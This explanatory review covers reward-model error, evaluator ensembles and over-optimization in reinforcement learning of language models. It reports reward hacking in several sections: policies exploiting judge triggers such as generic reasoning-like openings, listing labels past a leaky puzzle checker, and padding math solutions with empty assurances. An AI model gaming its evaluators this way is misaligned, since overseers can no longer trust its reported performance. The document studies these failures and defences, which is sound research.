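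Weak software tests are another source of errors without a reusable trigger. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares training on a set of short Python tasks with their original tests, about three per task, and with about 105 additional tests per task. Both conditions used the same random seeds and number of steps. In the main model family, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks was only 0.20 points lower than with the additional tests, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap.

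On the tasks identified in advance as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. But the policy doesn't seem to have learned a general method of passing weak tests. On the task with the most persistent errors, the 55 programs with confirmed bugs were all different. Untrained models also made the characteristic mistakes on most of the tasks examined, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes rather than taught new ones.

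These runs used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and mostly lasted 400 steps, so a larger model or a longer run might still find a general exploit. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a worse outcome. When its developers added programming problems with weak tests to their training data, accuracy on the test set dropped suddenly midway through training. They also added unfiltered problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false approvals as the other study does.

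### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The policy's starting probabilities also determine the effect of an error in the theory that Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) develop in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They consider a single prompt, scores between −1 and 1, and a simple policy in which each output has its own adjustable log-probability, up to a constant shared by all outputs. Training raises that value for an output y at the rate

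π(y) · (r(y) − average score)

where r(y) is the output's score. An output therefore gains quickly only if it scores above average and the policy already produces it fairly often.

Suppose the best answer scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer scores 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and everything else scores −1. The average score is −0.62. The best answer's value rises at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. Shang and colleagues prove that making the best answer rarer at the start can extend this delay without limit.

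A *beneficial* error is one that prevents this. If the evaluator mistakenly scores the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly towards the best answer.

A wrong score is *benign* if it stays below the policy's average score, because the output still loses probability. It is also benign if the starting policy almost never produces the output. *Harmful* errors include the familiar case where a bad output scores higher than the best one. They also include a middling score for a bad output that the starting policy often produces, which can hold the policy back even though the best output still scores highest.

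The theorem about rare outputs gives less reassurance than it seems to. It guarantees that the error changes the policy by at most ε up to time T if the affected outputs' combined starting probability is at most

2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest error in score and B measures the size of the features that describe outputs. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the limit is about 1 in 2.2 million at T = 1 and 1 in 48 billion at T = 2. Training may tolerate errors on more common outputs than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The phrases that Egashira and colleagues call rare are far outside its range.

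Experiments on partial credit support the account of mediocre outputs. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, awarding half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while awarding a point only for following both could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, either scheme tended to work. In some other runs, however, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing scoring failed.

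They also used the classification to evaluate reward models. Ranking accuracy, the usual measure, falls whenever a reward model scores a worse answer above a better one. Their measure ignores such a mistake if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. In a test with 13 reward models and four policies, their measure usually predicted policy improvement better than ranking accuracy did. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is a weak guide for choosing a reward model.

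### Natural checkers and language-model judges

Researchers chose the triggers in the arithmetic experiments, but Gupta and Joshi, in their survey of 58 studies, found the same pattern in checkers whose errors nobody had planted. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger tend to cause plateaus or collapse. Random errors mostly slow learning, while patterned errors without a usable trigger lower accuracy gradually or have little effect.

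Checkers differ in the kind of error they usually make. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. False rejections by rule-based checkers are a milder problem, but they can still hurt training. In one study, the trained model scored 54.46% when those rejections were corrected and 51.82% when they weren't.

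Judges are especially vulnerable because one trigger can work on almost any question. Some approve responses that have no real content, or that begin with a generic phrase suggesting careful reasoning. Such openings raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for one widely used open model and to 6.0% for a stronger commercial one. Larger judges were not reliably less vulnerable. In one training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs ended up as a single stock phrase.

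Programs that check answers can also have loopholes that work on every task. One checker for logic puzzles was supposed to reward policies for inferring a rule, but it tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. Policies learned to list the labels instead, and after about 250 steps their true performance began to diverge from the reward. Such a loophole is therefore dangerous whether the checker is a program or a judge. The gaps in the short Python tests, by contrast, were specific to each task.

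Natural triggers also differ from planted ones because the policy may not discover them. Against one judge, 5 of 10 otherwise similar runs collapsed. In another study, researchers gave judges eight biases, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps. A short trial run could therefore miss an exploit that appears later. Trained models can also mislead human raters, but the evidence on judges doesn't show how often.

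The available defenses are incomplete. One team retrained a judge to reject the triggers they had found, which reduced the average number of false approvals during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse caused by those triggers. A new search still found triggers that retrained judges approved 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the studies in the survey tested a defense against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

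The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, most use mathematical tasks, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. The reliance on Qwen matters because model families can respond differently to the same loophole. In one experiment, researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which exploited a faulty test. During reinforcement learning, two of the six, both Qwen models, then learned to exploit the test heavily. Several important results also depend on a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi point out that exploitable errors do not yet have a theory comparable to the one for random errors.

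## Averaging raters and reward models whose errors are shared

A natural defense against exploitable errors is to score every output with several evaluators and average the results, since one evaluator may wrongly reward a phrase that another does not. Averaging works well on errors that differ between evaluators, but it can't remove an error they all make.

### The effective number of evaluators

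Suppose J evaluators score the same output, and each one's error has variance var(X). Let r be the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of their mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances, each equal to var(X), and J(J − 1) covariances, which average r · var(X). The result is

var(mean error) = var(X) · (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

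As J grows, this falls towards r · var(X) but no lower. To see what the correlation costs, one can ask how many evaluators with independent errors would give an equally accurate average. That effective number is

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

Nine evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9/4.12, or about 2.2, independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent evaluators.

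The table applies the formula to the earlier best-of-100 example, in which quality and each evaluator's error have a variance of 1 and all errors are fixed. Each entry is the winner's expected quality.

| Evaluators | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.99 |
| 9 | 2.38 | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| No limit | 2.51 | 2.39 | 2.13 |

Averaging three evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 works slightly better than averaging nine whose errors have a correlation of 0.39. Finding evaluators that make different mistakes can therefore help more than adding evaluators of the same kind.

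### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for large panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of voters choosing between two options. If they vote independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows and approaches 1.

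With correlated votes, one can substitute the effective number. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for voters who are each right with probability p:

P(majority is right) ≈ Φ( (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)/J_eff) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Nine independent voters who are each right 67.5% of the time reach the right majority about 87% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the figure is about 71%, and adding more voters can't raise it much above 72%.

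Raters can violate the independence premise without communicating. In the earlier example of invented sources, each rater approved 80% of the answers that cited one. If nine raters judge each such answer separately, a majority will approve it 98% of the time. The raters are worse than chance on this type of answer, so a larger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely. Across all answers, their errors are correlated because they all fail on the same type.

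### Nine language models with two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

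The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes their votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated independent votes using each model's actual pattern of mistakes at three levels of difficulty, the panel was right on about 94%. On the 319 pairs where all nine models gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

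Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem of shared errors. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different families, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Methods that weight the judges by their estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the simulated one.

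How hard a pair is for people explains little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs on which people disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Some pairs could still be hard for language models in ways that human disagreement doesn't reflect.

Best-of-n sampling is affected by the mistakes evaluators share when judging answers to the same prompt. In a separate test closer to this setting, the same nine models compared pairs of answers on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and had 1.99 effective votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%, although identifying the best judge requires the answer key.

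Human panels may be more diverse than panels of models. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence pairs and 4.0 to 4.8 on two similar datasets. The comparison somewhat favors people because the answer key came from the same annotators.

### Disagreement reveals only individual error

Developers without an answer key often look at how much the evaluators disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this can reveal. Suppose each evaluator's error on an output is C + I_j, where C is the same for all evaluators and I_j is specific to evaluator j, and all these parts are independent. Then

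var(mean error) = var(C) + var(I)/J

expected disagreement = var(I) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the J scores for one output. Averaging reduces the individual part and leaves the shared part untouched, while disagreement contains no trace of the shared part.

Imagine two panels of nine reward models, where each model's error has a total variance of 1. In the first panel, all of the error is individual, so the panel's expected disagreement is 0.89 and its mean error has a variance of 0.11. In the second, 90% of the error variance is shared, so the expected disagreement is 0.09 and the mean error has a variance of 0.91. A developer who trusted the panel with less disagreement would pick the one whose mean error has about eight times the variance.

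No analysis of the scores alone can separate shared error from true quality. If every reward model gives long answers two extra points, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers were two points better and the models had no bias. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any function of the output to true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Developers therefore need outside evidence about quality, or an assumption about how the errors arise, to detect shared error.

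Disagreement is still informative about errors that evaluators don't share. In Kohli's study, the panel was right on 90.9% of the pairs where the judges were unanimous and 63.1% of the pairs where they disagreed. Disagreement has been less useful for deciding which outputs people should label next. Afrin and Shihab cite an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which choosing comparisons by disagreement among reward models worked no better than choosing them at random.

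### Why one noisy reference isn't enough

Researchers can get outside evidence by comparing the panel with a more trusted judge, but this judge also makes errors. Let its reference score be V + N, where N is its error. Subtracting this score from evaluator j's score gives an estimated error of X_j − N. Because N appears in every estimate, the evaluators seem to share an error that actually comes from the reference.

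Error in the reference can make the effective number of evaluators appear much smaller than it is. Suppose nine evaluators have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the reference has an independent error with the same variance. Each estimated error then has a variance of 2, and any two have a covariance of 1. The estimated correlation is therefore 0.5, and the effective number appears to be 1.8 instead of 9.

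A second reference with an independent error solves this problem. The researcher measures one evaluator's error against the first reference, which gives X_j − N₁, and the other's against the second, which gives X_k − N₂. The covariance between these two measurements equals the covariance between X_j and X_k, because the reference errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. Measuring one evaluator against both references gives its error variance in the same way. In simulations by Afrin and Shihab, estimates from two references stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625, while the estimate from one reference rose as that reference's noise increased.

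Two language models probably won't meet the independence condition if they learned from similar text. Afrin and Shihab think the method is most credible when the references work differently, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Open-ended prompts have no exact checker, and the two learned references they tried on them ranked answers in somewhat opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.21.

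Kohli's figures have a related weakness. If the most common human label is wrong or debatable, nine models that all give a better label count as nine simultaneous mistakes. This probably doesn't explain most of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

### How selection magnifies the remaining error

Even a small shared error can matter when developers select from many outputs. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage for the best of K candidates by average score. If the mean error has light tails, with sub-Gaussian variance v, the winner's expected overstatement is at most

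√(2v log K)

plus any error that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Its expected quality is at most twice this amount below that of the best candidate. The constant error drops out of this second bound.

The next table gives the bound on overstatement when each evaluator's error is normal with a variance of 1.

| Candidates (K) | One evaluator | Nine, r = 0.39 | Nine, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
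| 100 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 2.90 | 1.43 |

Selecting from more candidates gradually offsets the benefit of the panel. The upper bound on the overstatement is the same for nine correlated evaluators with about 23,000 candidates as for one evaluator with 100. The actual overstatement is usually smaller than the bound. In the earlier example, with one evaluator and 100 candidates, it was 1.77.

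The candidates may also come from a search that reacts to earlier scores, as long as the errors keep the same light tails whatever the search has already found. A policy in training can break this condition by learning which features all the evaluators overrate, so the slow growth with K is not guaranteed in reinforcement learning.

### Reward models that differ in their random seeds

The early experiments on ensembles of reward models reached different conclusions, largely because they tested different kinds of shared error. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five smaller reward models on labels taken from its preferences, and in some runs they flipped 25% of these labels at random. The five models had identical training data and differed only in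 the random seed for the final training stage, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the part that outputs the score.

The researchers combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the scores.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, all three improved final results over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with flipped ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimization, but the mean showed some when the labels were noisy.

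The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final score.

The disagreement among the five models helps explain these results. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy trained on the models' mean score, but by only about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean apparently led the policy to outputs that some of the models overrated and others didn't.

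This setting was favorable for ensembles. Apart from the random flips, the labels matched the stand-in for true quality, so the five models had no consistent rater bias to learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a chat assistant. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size, which were nearly equally accurate on data similar to their training data.

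The models' scores diverged on selected outputs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, keeping the best of 64 summaries raised the selecting reward model's average score for the summaries from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models from the same pretrained copy gave the selected summaries an average of 2.63, while those from other copies gave an average of 2.35. Models with the same pretraining thus shared more of the selecting model's errors.

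A likely reason is that pretraining determines most of the features a reward model uses to represent text. Two reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can be trained on the preference data in different orders and still give an unfamiliar summary similar scores. Pretraining with different seeds changes those features, partly because each model is trained on a different sample of text. The reward models' errors are then less correlated, so averaging removes more of them.

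The ensembles' results followed the same order. When five of the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries by mean score, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time if the models had different pretraining seeds, and 87.3% if only their fine-tuning seeds differed. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. Judgments from a separate language model that hadn't seen the preference data also favored the ensembles, but showed more over-optimization in reinforcement learning.

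Even different pretraining seeds didn't always prevent quality from falling. With the smallest reward models, lowering the KL penalty's weight from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the larger model's average score for summaries from −0.34 to −0.82.

### Failures that survived in every reward model

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined how policies' outputs changed during reinforcement learning against the ensembles with different pretraining. The chat assistant began to write lists in about half of its answers, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the posts. In the third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

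Policies trained on the individual reward models showed the same tendencies. The length and copying probably came from the raters, who slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more. All five models learned this preference, and reinforcement learning pushed it far beyond anything in the data. The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

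Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for outputs near the boundary between good and bad, but not for outputs far from the training data. If every reward model extrapolates a mild preference for length in the same direction, they will all give a very long summary a high score. Their agreement will make that score look reliable, even though scores are least reliable for outputs so unlike the training data.

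### Mean, minimum or variance penalty

The following invented example shows which errors each rule can catch. Five reward models score three answers, and the penalized score is the mean minus half the variance.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| One model overrates it | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
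| All models overrate it | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the sound answer, while the minimum and the penalty both rank it below. All three rules rank the answer that every model overrates first.

The cautious rules can also penalize good answers. The minimum discards a good answer if a single model underrates it, and the variance penalty lowers its score if the models disagree. If individual errors are normal and equally large, the mean uses the scores most efficiently. The cautious rules are better suited to occasional large errors in one or two models.

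This fits the mixed results. Coste and colleagues found that the mean did worse under noisy labels, where individual errors were large. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences. On summaries, the variance-based penalty beat the mean by 73.1% to 72.1% with the smallest reward models, but the mean beat the penalty by 90.0% to 89.5% with the largest. On assistant answers, the mean beat the minimum by 81.6% to 79.2%.

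Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. Bradley–Terry scores don't, so the lowest score may come from a model whose scores for that prompt are all low. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each model to keep the average of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

Afrin and Shihab compared the rules again in 2026, with five judges and 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school-level mathematics problems. The selected answer was right 10.0% of the time with the mean and 10.8% with each of the minimum, the variance penalty and weights based on the judges' covariances. This difference is well within the statistical uncertainty. Because the policy solved only 3% of problems per attempt, the test could hardly have detected a modest advantage for any rule. Using five judges instead of one did raise the share of right answers, by an average of 2.8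 percentage points.

Some recent theory refines these methods without removing shared error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces each single score with a probability distribution and uses it to derive one adjusted score for training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how quickly an ensemble's average converges when its members come from the same distribution of training runs. More runs bring the average closer to that distribution's mean, but if every run learns to overrate long answers, the mean overrates them too.

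### Training against four evaluators

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested whether several language-model judges could withstand a long training run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the GSM8K word problems without giving the evaluator the correct answers. The evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it assigned to "Yes".

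When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, close to the result of training on the real answers. After much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions repeated the final answer many times or were filled with empty assurances that it must be correct.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had learned patterns of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded.

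This average was fairly cautious, because a logarithm heavily penalizes a confident "No". If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the averaged reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. To score well, the policy had to find solutions that no evaluator firmly rejected. Rentschler and Roberts didn't test taking the minimum score or penalizing variance, but neither would help against an error that all four evaluators made.

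A small amount of outside information did help. When the researchers went back to a single evaluator and showed it the right answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With answers to 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

The logarithm may explain why so few answers were enough. Suppose empty assurances raise the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99% when the evaluator doesn't have the correct answer, which adds 0.04 to the reward. If the evaluator has the answer and gives a wrong solution a 0.1% probability of "Yes", the reward falls by about 6.9. Even if the evaluator has the answer to only 1% of problems, that loss outweighs the gain on the other 99%. This remedy needs some answers that developers can trust, which are much easier to get for school-level mathematics than for open-ended writing.

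## Measuring over-optimization with a gold-standard reward model

Averaging reward models delays over-optimization but does not rule it out, so developers still need to know how far they can optimize before quality starts to fall. Finding that point requires measuring quality many times during optimization, and detecting small differences takes many human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting these ratings by treating a large reward model's score as the true quality. Researchers call such a model a gold-standard reward model and its output the gold score.

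### How the experiment works

Gao and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, and treated its score as true quality.
2. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The researchers labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner.
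3. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. These smaller models are the *proxies*.
4. They optimized policies for a proxy's score, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score along the way.

The gold model affects training only through the labels, as human raters would. To make the scores comparable, the researchers set the starting policy's average score to 0 for every reward model and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

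One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, it picked an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score varies erratically on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

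### Two formulas for the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score:

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, a determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and b determines how soon it starts to fall.

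For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at

d = a / (2b)

where the gold score peaks at a²/(4b). The score is back at its starting level when d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence. The table shows two invented proxies with a = 1.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, b = 0.2 | Gold score, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
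| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 | 2.30 |

With b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates to reach. The score then falls slowly, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With b = 0.1, reaching the peak would take about 200 billion candidates, so in practice nobody would see the gold score fall.

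For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at a distance of 4.5, or about 20 nats. The gold score returns to zero at about 148 nats, which reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, can readily reach.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which grows roughly in proportion to d. A developer who sees only proxy scores therefore can't use these formulas to find where the gold score peaks.

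In the earlier best-of-n calculation, where quality and independent error were normal and equally large, the winner's quality was about 0.93d for every n in the table, compared with about 1.3d for a perfect evaluator. Error of this kind lowers a and leaves b near zero. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the shortfall in a to regressional Goodhart. They attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimized outputs differ from those the proxy was trained on.

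Their explanation of b is less certain for best-of-n. The candidates come from the same policy that generated the proxy's training data, so the selected outputs are rare but not of a new kind. As the example with hard-to-check answers showed, quality can also fall under best-of-n when errors are larger on some answers than on others. We can't tell from the fitted curve which explanation is right.

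### What changes the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every proxy size. Both constants followed smooth trends as proxy size increased, which let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for a given size.

More labels also helped, though the trends in a and b were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing for their scores achieved little. Training repeatedly on the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a prediction loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

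Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy and found that the larger policy did not over-optimize sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies peaked at nearly the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes faster. However, they compared only two sizes, both small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about much stronger policies.

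Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods, because policy changes unrelated to the reward also increase it. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

At any given divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one but no higher gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. It also made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early. This can prevent a decline in the gold score if training settles before the peak. Gao and colleagues caution that these results may depend on their training settings.

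Their formula also predicts what happens if developers collect new labels and fit a new proxy several times during training. Suppose there are k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with the same a and b. Each adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), for a total of

d (a − b log d + b log k)

The gain over a single round is b·d·log k. Its growth slows with each round, because log k rises by 0.69 with the second round, 0.41 with the third and 0.29 with the fourth. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated rounds against a gold model. Over-optimization diminished from round to round, and the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most robust approach, but left less room for optimization.

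### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs. As shown earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty reweights the outputs of π₀ by e^(r/β) for a reward r. DPO inverts this formula, so any policy π implies a reward of β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. It trains the policy so that these implied rewards predict the raters' choices, without fitting a reward model or generating new outputs during training.

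DPO also over-optimizes, according to Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β. Lower values let a model diverge further from the reference model. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. As β fell and divergence grew, this win rate rose and then declined. With the loosest limits on divergence, the models did best after seeing about a quarter of the data and then got worse.

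The 1-billion-parameter models over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This differs from Gao and colleagues' result for policy size, but the two aren't directly comparable because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy. Small models also relied more on simple features. The implied reward followed answer length much more closely in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the over-optimization.

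Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to their results, using win rates in place of gold scores. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fit about as well as Gao's formula, and it has the general shape of the best-of-n formula. The finding that transfers is therefore a curve that rises and then falls as d increases, rather than the specific logarithmic form.

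People provided the preference labels here, whereas the gold model provided them in Gao's experiment. A falling win rate, as judged by GPT-4, may therefore partly reflect differences between the raters' preferences and GPT-4's.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

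√( min{log M, K} )

Their theory imagines a fixed collection of possible responses whose gold scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share p of them relevant. Whatever method the developers use, the gain can't exceed

σ √( 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

The limit combines two bounds. The first is the earlier bound for light-tailed scores, which allows a gain of at most σ√(2K) for a divergence of K. The second comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. Even if the developers knew the best of those 2pM responses, its score would on average exceed the mean by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

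If p is 1%, the gain with 3,000 comparisons is at most 2.9 standard deviations, and this limit stops rising once K exceeds 4.1 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising at 8.7 nats, where it is 4.2 standard deviations, so a hundred times as much data raises it by less than half.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a method can come within a constant factor of this limit. It uses the M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The growth rate is the same if the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, but the constant is smaller.

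Their practical rule is to let the KL budget grow with log M, where M is the amount of data, so ten times as much data allows 2.3 more nats. For best-of-n, where the divergence is about log n − 1, that allows up to ten times as many candidates.

One experiment measured how the peak gold score grows with M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, for M from 600 to 300,000. The gold model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each trained proxy was used for best-of-n selection on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the peak was the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, growth in proportion to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

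Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. For M between 600 and 300,000, the square root of log M is nearly a linear function of log M, so it is hard to tell from these data which fits better. Only the larger proxies with clean labels gave statistically significant support for the square root.

For the noise test, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model instead of always marking the better answer as the winner, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The same formula still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation, but log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The errors were random, because the chance of an error depended only on the difference between the two gold scores. The test therefore doesn't measure the effect of raters who favor a particular feature.

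### Where the two laws agree and differ

In both laws, the gold score at first rises roughly in proportion to √K, so each further gain requires more divergence than the last. Gao's curve later turns down, while the curve of Aouad and colleagues levels off.

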